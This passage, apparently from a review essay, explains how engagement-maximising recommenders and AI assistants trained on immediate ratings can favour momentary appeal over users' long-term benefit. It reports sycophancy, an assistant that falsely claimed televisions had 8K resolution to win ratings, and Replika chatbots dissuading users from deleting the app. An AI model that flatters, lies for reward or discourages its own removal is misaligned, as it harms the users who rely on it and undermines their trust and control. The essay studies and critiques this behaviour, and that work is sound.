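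| Feed | p | q | v | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Better videos | 0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 10 | 21 |
| More moreish videos | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Drawn-out videos | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double her average session length, but better videos more than double her net benefit while the other two halve it. A site that measures only average session length would rate all three equally successful.

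The last row doesn't involve impulse. A tutorial series might take ten videos to teach her what five could have, so she gets the same total value of 15 but spends twice as much time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than other available content, it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, or both.

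If the site keeps making its videos more moreish, her sessions lengthen to 15 videos at p = 0.91, where her net benefit reaches zero. Her engagement rises steadily up to that point, and beyond it she suddenly stops opening the app.

A more moreish feed can be better for her, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + p. Her net benefit is then highest at p = 0.55, where it is 11.5 and she watches 6.2 videos, including 1.2 that she doesn't want. Engagement is highest at p = 0.94, where she watches 19.7 videos and gains nothing. A designer who tried to eliminate all unwanted viewing would also miss the best feed for her.

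### How a site could tell the difference

Whether people open the app depends on how much their time is worth elsewhere, which varies from person to person. On the original feed, anyone whose time is worth less than 3 per video opens the app, while on the moreish or drawn-out feed only those whose time is worth less than 1.5 do. Either change would lengthen sessions among the people who kept using the app, but fewer people would use it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how many people use a service and how often, as well as how long they stay.

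A site can also ask people how long they meant to stay. If the student wanted five videos and watched ten, p/(1 − p) is 5 and p is 0.83. The site can survey satisfaction too. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Surveys produce far less data than viewing records, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find where engagement is a reliable measure, and then using engagement there. It is reliable when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item.

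Break reminders can also test whether a feed is moreish. Suppose one item in five is a break that takes as long as a video, has no value or pull, and leaves the student's interest unchanged. On the moreish feed, her session shrinks from 10 items to 8.25 and her net benefit rises from 5 to 6.75. On the original feed, the breaks lower her net benefit from 10 to 8.75, because she could already leave whenever she wanted. A sharp fall in viewing after a site introduces breaks is therefore evidence that its content is moreish.

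Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p, q or v for any real service. They also assume that the user stays the same however much she watches, whereas a real user may form a habit.

### Why the most enriching recommendation can fail

Anwar and colleagues study which item a person picks instead of when she leaves. Their model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where watching something requires a decision, better than feeds of short posts. Each item has an enrichment, which is its value to the user apart from its pull, and a temptation, which is the pull. As in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, there is no second self. She chooses the option with the highest score:

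choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Here c is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options always include something outside the platform, such as a game or exam revision.

Suppose the student's c is 0.25. A game has enrichment 2 and temptation 10, so it scores 8. Revision has enrichment 9 and temptation 3, so it scores 4.5. The last two columns show the enrichment she gets when the site recommends a single video.

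| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | If she could play instead | If she could revise instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 (plays) | 9 (revises) |
| Popular science | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 6 (watches) | 6 (watches) |
| Cats | 1 | 12 | 9.25 | 1 (watches) | 1 (watches) |

The lecture is the most enriching item, but she never watches it. One of the paper's authors had the same experience with *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. The author ordered it as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

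If she would otherwise play a game, the site should recommend the popular science video, because it is tempting enough for her to choose over the game and is better for her. If she would otherwise be revising, the site should recommend the lecture or nothing, so that she goes back to work. If it is unclear which she would do, the site should recommend the science video whenever the chance of the game is above three in seven.

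Anwar and colleagues prove that this one-step calculation is also the best policy over many rounds. In each round, the recommender picks the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting the enrichment the user would get from her outside option if she declined. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because declined items stay available and her tastes don't depend on what she has watched. The proof assumes that the recommender has every relevant number except which outside option she has that day.

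An extra recommendation can harm the user in this model. If the site adds the cat video to any of these menus, the student picks it and gets 1. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar effect in a version of their model where users choose from several previews. If each of five previews has a 20% chance of triggering an impulse, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Maximising engagement usually leads a site to offer more choices than is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it offers too few.

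### Separating the two values with ratings and choices

A site's records contain neither enrichment nor temptation. Anwar and colleagues estimate both by comparing people's choices with the ratings they give afterwards. A rating depends on the same two values, but with a different weight, f, on enrichment:

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

They assume that f is greater than c for every user, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

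Suppose the student's f is 0.75, and the science video has a rating score of 6.75 and a choice score of 8.25. The rating score minus the choice score equals (f − c) × (enrichment − temptation). Here that difference is −1.5 and f − c is 0.5, so enrichment is 3 lower than temptation. Only an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 9 fit both scores. If f and c were equal, the two scores would be the same and the ratings would add no information.

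In practice the site does not know f or c, and a choice shows only which option scored highest. The program therefore estimates f and c together with a short list of numbers representing each user and item. It adjusts all of these until it predicts the ratings closely and scores each chosen option above the rejected ones. It also assumes that outside options have normally distributed choice scores, and that the site knows their average enrichment, perhaps from brief surveys about what people do elsewhere.

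The assumption about ratings is essential. If the student instead gave enrichment a weight of 0.25 when rating and 0.75 when choosing, the science video would have a rating score of 8.25 and a choice score of 6.75. A program that assumed the usual weights would calculate an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 6, which swaps the true values. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

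Knowing only that f is greater than c is not enough to determine the values either. If the designer assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, the original scores would imply an enrichment of 6.75 and a temptation of 8.75. Other attempts to infer preferences from behaviour face a similar ambiguity.

Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption with psychological theories of reflection but don't test it. The closest evidence they cite is a 2009 study of the DVD rental service Quickflix by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, who examined the order in which customers rented and returned films and found a gap between the films people queued and the order in which they watched them. This supports a distinction between planned and immediate choices, but it does not show that ratings match the planned ones better. A more direct test would be to have people choose films for tonight and for next week,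 then check which choices their ratings match better.

### Simulated users and film ratings

Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside options. Most users had a c near 0.25 and an f near 0.75. For the first 25 rounds, users saw 15 random items at a time to supply data for the estimates. For the next 50 rounds, they saw 15 items chosen by the new recommender or by one of four others, which ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. The researchers ran each simulation five times.

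In one setting, items on the platform had an average enrichment of 10 and temptation of 0, compared with −5 and 11.7 for outside options. The new recommender gave users the most enrichment. Ranking by clicks or temptation gave them more than ranking by ratings or enrichment, because it kept them away from the worse outside options.

In the other setting, outside options had an average enrichment of 15 and temptation of −10, so most people were better off elsewhere. The new recommender again did best, while the conventional ones reduced enrichment by keeping people on the platform. The new recommender also kept its lead when it had to estimate the values from data, and when the researchers drew the items' values from skewed distributions with more extreme values. The paper presents the scores only as bar charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the advantage.

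The second test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million ratings of 87,500 films by about 201,000 people. MovieLens records which films people rated but not which films a site offered them, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the offers. They sampled some users and films, treated 25 of each user's ratings as separate occasions for watching a film, and reconstructed what a ratings-based recommender would have suggested each time. They treated rated films outside the sample as outside options. They set f to 1, so that ratings measured enrichment exactly.

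They then estimated temptation and the other unknowns, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. The new recommender produced more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks did.

This test shows that the method works on realistic patterns of taste if the model is right, but it does not show that the recommender would help real viewers. The ratings are real, but the offers and the viewing in the 50 rounds are simulated, and the simulated viewers follow the same choice rule that the recommender assumes. The outside option is always another film, so the data contain nothing about sleep, work or gambling. Setting f to 1 also assumes away the main uncertainty about ratings.

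Simulation is common in this field because nobody can observe what a person would have experienced without the recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) give this reason for simulating a recommender of outings in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Their system suggests an outing only if the user's enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the burden of the trip, or if the outing's expected shortfall from her best alternative is small. Otherwise, it can abstain. The system does not separate impulse from considered preference, but the paper develops the idea that a recommender should sometimes make no suggestion.

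Ordinary personalisation can also benefit people. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off on average than a single list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven. The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that engagement can be a good guide for some kinds of content.

### Training an algorithm that maximises engagement

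A user might not need a new recommender if she could train the existing one by refusing what she does not want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead she would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's reflective system decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive system determines how long she stays. The algorithm observes what she accepts and recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

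One of Shirali's examples is a student who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose she gets a reward of 10 from calm music and 8 from the singer, but listens to the singer twice as long. Most other listeners prefer the singer, so the algorithm recommends the singer first.

If she accepts, she gets 8 now and 8 from every later recommendation, for a total of 8/(1 − γ), where γ is her discount factor per recommendation. If she refuses, she gets nothing now but 10 from each recommendation after that, for a total of 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. The general threshold is

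horizon > reward of the better item/(reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item)

The closer the two rewards are, the further ahead the student has to look. If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead. A student who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, so the algorithm has no reason to change. This calculation applies when too few people share her wishes. If enough people do, their willingness to refuse the singer leads the algorithm to start with calm music, so she doesn't have to give anything up.

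A signal that takes a little effort to send makes training easier. Suppose the app adds a "not interested" button, and the effort of pressing it lowers her payoff by 1. Only people who want calm music would press it when offered the singer, so the algorithm can identify her even if she sometimes accepts the singer. She can do so just under half the time, because at that rate calm music still produces more engagement. The first recommendation then gives her about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5 recommendations. If pressing the button took no effort, the threshold would be 3, and if the effort lowered her payoff by 4, the button would not help.

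These figures assume that the algorithm can already predict accurately how each type of user behaves, and that the user knows her own rewards. A user who is unsure what a refusal will achieve has less reason to give up a song she likes. Shirali does not test the model on users.

### Field evidence on engagement and self-control

In a 2023 study of Twitter, now X, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared recommendations based on engagement with ones based on stated preferences. According to Anwar and colleagues, users had fewer negative emotions and were more satisfied with political tweets chosen by stated preferences, such as posts from accounts they follow. Engagement-based recommendations also contained more antisocial content. Following an account is a rough sign of considered preference, though, and the reported gain in satisfaction applies only to political tweets.

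The most detailed experiment on self-control and social media changed people's incentives and tools instead of the ranking. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and recorded their screen time with an app. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and independently randomized two treatments.

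One treatment let participants set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. Limits were optional, but 78% of participants set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

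The other treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, which the recommender models above do not include.

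Participants accurately predicted the lasting effect of the payments but did little about it in advance. Someone who knows that the payments are coming, and that habits persist, should start cutting down early. In the three weeks before the payments began, participants reduced their use by only 12% of the amount the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of habits. This is discouraging for Shirali's remedy, which also requires people to give something up now to improve their later choices.

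Participants predicted their own self-control fairly accurately. The control group underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This broadly supports Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users foresee how long they will stay.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because, in the model, using an app less today also weakens the habit tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

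*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later review of the experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that assumed everyone had the same self-control problems would fit both groups badly.

People can overuse an app and still benefit from it. If the student wanted five videos and 31% of her viewing were unwanted, she would watch 7.2 videos and her net benefit would fall from 10 to 7.8, so she would still open the app. Allcott and colleagues similarly estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

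The effects on well-being were modest. The payments raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. In a trial published in 2025, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05. None of these interventions changed the ranking. The 2020 experiment also excluded children and took place before short videos became so widespread.

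None of the papers by Kleinberg, Anwar, Shirali and their colleagues reports testing its model on a live service or names a platform that has adopted it. Some companies use related ideas. Facebook surveys its users, and some platforms let people add break reminders to their feeds. Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, argues that learning has to be as addictive as social media to compete with other phone apps, and acknowledges a trade-off between teaching people and keeping them on the app. His approach resembles recommending the popular science video when the alternative is a game.

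Companies also face legal pressure to change their designs. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in the American case *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Allcott and colleagues discuss requiring apps to include time limits, which would let users restrict their own use without the platform having to estimate anyone's enrichment or temptation.

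## AI assistants trained or designed for later outcomes

Developers usually train assistants such as ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses and say which they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Raters normally judge a response as soon as they have read it, before anyone has acted on it, so their preferences, like clicks on videos, don't measure its later effects.

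Suppose the student asks an assistant every morning how to spend her time, and rates the answer by how good the plan looks to her at that moment. As before, she values starting work at once at 3.00, and playing today and starting tomorrow at 3.20, so an assistant trained on her ratings will learn to suggest the second plan. It will suggest the same plan the next morning and get the same high rating, because her ratings, though sincere, don't account for the previous day's plan having fallen through. She will play every day and end up with the life worth 1.00.

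### Evidence that assistants favour the moment

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods are flawed because they treat what users prefer in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them over time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about people who ask assistants for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions. Both papers rely on other researchers' studies, and neither trains or tests a model.

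Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, or agreeing with users without good reason. Anderson and colleagues cite one study in which models endorsed users' questionable framings much more often than humans did, and another in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the model and less inclined to help others. In a third study, people readily followed a model's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. Denton and colleagues add evidence about skills, including a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

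These studies show that answers that people welcome can have poor or disappointing results, but not how much of the problem comes from training on immediate ratings. Specialists might lose skill with any tool that does part of their work, however it was trained. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one of several causes. They also report benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among users of AI companions who already had moderate social networks.

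OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT suggests that the pressure to please users affects widely used products. The company withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, and Anderson and colleagues note that users complained again when the assistant became colder. Both complaints were immediate reactions, so they don't show which version left people better off.

### Proposals for longer-term training

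Denton and colleagues want developers to collect evidence over days, months and years and to train models on several objectives at once, including immediate usefulness. They acknowledge that studies following people over time are hard to scale and that the results are hard to trace to anything a particular model did. They also warn against copying recommender systems, whose designers often define "long-term value" as whether users keep coming back, a measure by which an addictive service would do well.

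Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. Their example is a woman who keeps asking the assistant whether a silent romantic interest is just busy. Each comforting answer would please her, but weeks of such answers could keep her from looking honestly at the situation sooner.

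One proposal includes three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is to score each response for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out for the person. The most expensive is to follow people over time and compare whole series of conversations by their results. The first two still depend on outcome data, because researchers have to check the features and predictions against what later happened to people.

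The optional mode is meant to answer the charge of paternalism, so users can override the assistant or leave the mode. This freedom makes the mode less effective for someone like the student, who might choose a coach on Sunday evening and switch to a concierge on Monday morning, when the coach tells her to work. If the switch took effect only the next day, as new app limits did in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, the mode would become a commitment device.

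### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

An experiment can isolate the effect of immediate ratings by training the same model twice, once on ratings given straight after a conversation and once on ratings given after the outcome is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do this with a method they call hindsight simulation. It has three steps:

1. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
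2. A second model, the world model, simulates what follows from the decision.
3. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees the outcome and then judges the assistant.

The method removes an incentive for the assistant to mislead raters. If raters have to predict the outcome themselves, the assistant can raise its score by making them too optimistic. The world model instead supplies the outcome without access to what the assistant said, so exaggeration doesn't raise the score this way. The world model may be inaccurate, but the assistant cannot influence its errors.

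Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each setting, the assistant could see the price and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. For example, a shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution would have to ask whether an option had it. The user could choose one option or none. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a test set of 1,200 examples. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user who gave the ratings and also served as the world model.

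The utility score depends on what the user ended up with. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that lacks the required feature scores −1. Choosing an option that has the feature scores the price of the cheapest such option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest was $1,000 scores 0.67.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO and DPO are standard training methods. PPO trains the model on scores for its own new responses, and DPO trains it directly on pairs of responses that raters have compared. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

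| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The assistant trained on immediate ratings pleased customers, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the assistant trained with hindsight told the truth. Training with hindsight also worked with a weaker world model, though utility under PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself.

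For restaurants and courses, the researchers used Llama-3-8B and again found that training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility substantially. The paper presents these results only as charts. Hindsight training also made the shopping assistant somewhat more truthful on unrelated tests for hallucinations (invented facts), where its average score was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

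The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

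| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward bad advice, because the two assistants started from the same model and differed only in their training. It is weaker evidence of how often commercial assistants give such advice. The models were small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. The participants chose from fixed questions, read prewritten responses, and shopped to meet requirements set by someone else.

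### False predictions and conflicting preferences

The shoppers made poor choices because they had false beliefs. Someone who needed 8K resolution still needed it when the television arrived, and regretted the purchase because the television lacked it. If the student is naive, her morning ratings also reflect a false belief, that she will start work tomorrow.

Hindsight can correct that belief if the simulation runs long enough. Suppose the rater judges each simulation as the student would on the first morning. When advised to play today, the simulated student plays every day, and when advised to work, she works every day. As with her personal rule, work is better than play only over four or more days, so a shorter simulation would still favour the advice to play.

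Liang and colleagues prove that the error from ending a simulation early shrinks exponentially. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

The student's classmate discounts both rewards at 0.9, and the rewards lie between 0.3 and 0.5 on any day of play or work. The error is at most 0.63 after 10 days and 0.08 after 30. For a television, one step that reveals the resolution may be enough.

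Suppose that someone will lock the games tomorrow whatever the student does today. If she plays today, she will start work in the morning, so her plan contains no false prediction. She still prefers to play once first, though the evening before she slightly preferred to start right away. A perfect simulation would have shown her what she already expected at both times, so her two preferences would still conflict, and the designer would have to decide which rating to use.

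In the theory behind the method, Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as a single stream of rewards with one discount factor and one fixed set of preferences. Such a user ranks the same future options the same way on every date, so this conflict cannot arise and she needs only better information about outcomes.

### Long relationships with an assistant

Ratings become harder to interpret when someone uses the same assistant for months. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people can come to see a personalised assistant as a companion, and that this relationship changes what they want and how they judge the assistant. They use the term "social reward hacking" for cases where a system uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm a person's long-term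 well-being.

Flattery is one example, and discouraging a person from leaving is another. Kirk and colleagues report that chatbots from the companion app Replika have tried to dissuade users from deleting it. They also quote Replika's chief executive on the appeal of a companion that is always there and "never criticises you". They say it is unclear whether some developers treat the risk as a priority. Most of their examples come from user reports and studies of particular apps, which show that these behaviours occur but not how common they are.

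Kirk and colleagues describe a conflict between a person's present and future selves, and ask whether an assistant should satisfy immediate preferences or challenge them when this would help later. An assistant that finishes every task on request can make someone feel competent while depriving her of practice. They suggest that designers could sometimes add friction, such as a small barrier before a student gets the answer to an exercise. They leave open how much weight to give present well-being compared with later well-being.

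Hindsight is also limited when an assistant has a relationship with its user. A simulated outcome can prevent an assistant from benefiting from false claims about a television, but it does not prevent a companion from gradually making the user value its company more than her friends'. A rater whose preferences have changed in the same way could still approve of the result after a year. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem of changing preferences.

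### Whether models choose patiently

Researchers can also ask models to make the choices that economists use to measure patience in people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a series of eight choices between small sums at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first question at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers converted the answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

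The test was repeated after each model was told to be oriented towards the future or towards the present. A model that followed these instructions completely would change its discount factor by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. Several others barely changed, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose patiently when told to act as an AI, and less patiently when told to imagine living through a disaster.

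Telling these models to consider the long term did not reliably make them do so. The results are weak evidence about how models advise users, because the models were choosing for themselves rather than for a user with her own plans. They had to answer with a single number, and some gave the same number every time while others seemed to answer almost at random. All 12 models are now old, and the two that succeeded were both reasoning models, which have since become much more capable.

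Researchers could test an assistant's advice by describing the student's choice twice, once as a decision for tomorrow and once as a decision for today, with the same rewards and dates. An assistant that recommends work the evening before and play in the morning would reproduce her inconsistency. One that gives the same recommendation both times would be consistent, but its recommendation could still be wrong. Researchers could then have her ask for permission to play, to see whether the assistant changes its advice to please her.

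### Moving long-term value into the present

A designer can leave the student's preferences as they are and change the immediate rewards she faces. Falk Lieder and colleagues developed a method for this as part of their work on "cognitive prostheses", computer tools that compensate for the limits of human decision-making. *Gamification of Behavior Change* (2024) builds on that work and describes the principle that the best action in the long run should be the most appealing one in the short run. The designer treats activities as steps towards or away from a valuable goal, and awards points in proportion to how much each step raises or lowers total future happiness.

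On any morning, the student values play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3, so an immediate bonus above 0.2 for each day of work is enough to make her work. With a bonus of 0.21, work is worth 0.51, and she chooses it again the next morning for the same reason. She doesn't need foresight or willpower, because the bonus makes work worth more than play that same day.

A bonus can get the student to work without adding to her total reward. In the first example, the student with quasi-hyperbolic discounting values playing today at 8 and working today, which brings 10 tomorrow, at only 6.75. Suppose the designer gives her 9 today for working and takes away 10 tomorrow, when the reward for work arrives. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 still values work at 9, because losing 10 tomorrow cancels out gaining 9 today. The present-biased student now also values work at 9, which is more than the 8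 she gets from play, so she works.

This is a practical use of potential shaping, which also makes rewards hard to infer from behaviour. Anderson and colleagues mention it as a way to give an assistant more frequent training signals without changing which behaviour is best. They point out that someone still has to specify the long-term objective. The student's case shows why, since a designer who adds up the two rewards without discounting would give the points to play. A bonus for work makes sense only if the designer has already decided that work should come first.

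Scientific American reports on experiments by Lieder and colleagues with a tool of this kind. In one, the researchers gave 120 participants a list of writing assignments. Of those who used the tool, 85% completed every assignment, compared with 56% of those who did not. The psychologist Mike Oaksford, who was not involved, called the difference "quite impressive". The experiment is stronger evidence for an effect on procrastination than any simulation, because real people had to do the work. But the researchers chose the assignments, so the completion rate measures productivity, not whether participants spent their time as they would wish on reflection. A single list also cannot show whether points keep their appeal. If the student feels a bonus as worth 0.25 at first, she will go back to playing once it has lost a fifth of its value.

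### Bonuses, locks and advice

A larger bonus leaves the student less freedom. Suppose a friend visits and play is worth 0.8 that day. With a bonus of 0.21, the student works on ordinary days but spends this one with her friend, whereas with a bonus of 1 she works through the visit. A lock on the games would also prevent her from playing with her friend, unless she had arranged an exception in advance.

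A lock has an advantage over a bonus if resisting temptation takes effort. In the dual-self model with λ at 0.2, work is worth 7.4 to the student on the day and play is worth 8. A bonus of 0.6 that her short-run self enjoys raises the value of work to 8.12, so she works, but resisting the game still takes effort. If she had locked the game the day before, work would be worth 9 even without a bonus, because she would have nothing to resist.

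The student also has to accept the arrangement. If she can choose when a daily bonus begins, she prefers tomorrow, because she can play for one more day and then work every day after that, which she values at 3.20. If she can change the starting date every morning, she will keep postponing it and the bonus will never begin. She could put off a lock in the same way, so both the bonus and the lock need a starting date that she cannot change at the last moment.

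Plain advice changes less, because the student already agrees each morning that a life of work is better than a life of play, and hearing it again gives her no new reason to start today. Advice could help by correcting her expectations. For example, an assistant that has kept a record could tell her that she has planned to start tomorrow on each of the past 20 mornings. If she keeps a personal rule, this may persuade her that one more day of play will lead to many others, which would give her a reason to work. If she has no rule and treats each day as separate, she will believe the assistant and play anyway. The assistant could then offer her a lock or a bonus and let her decide the evening before whether to accept it.
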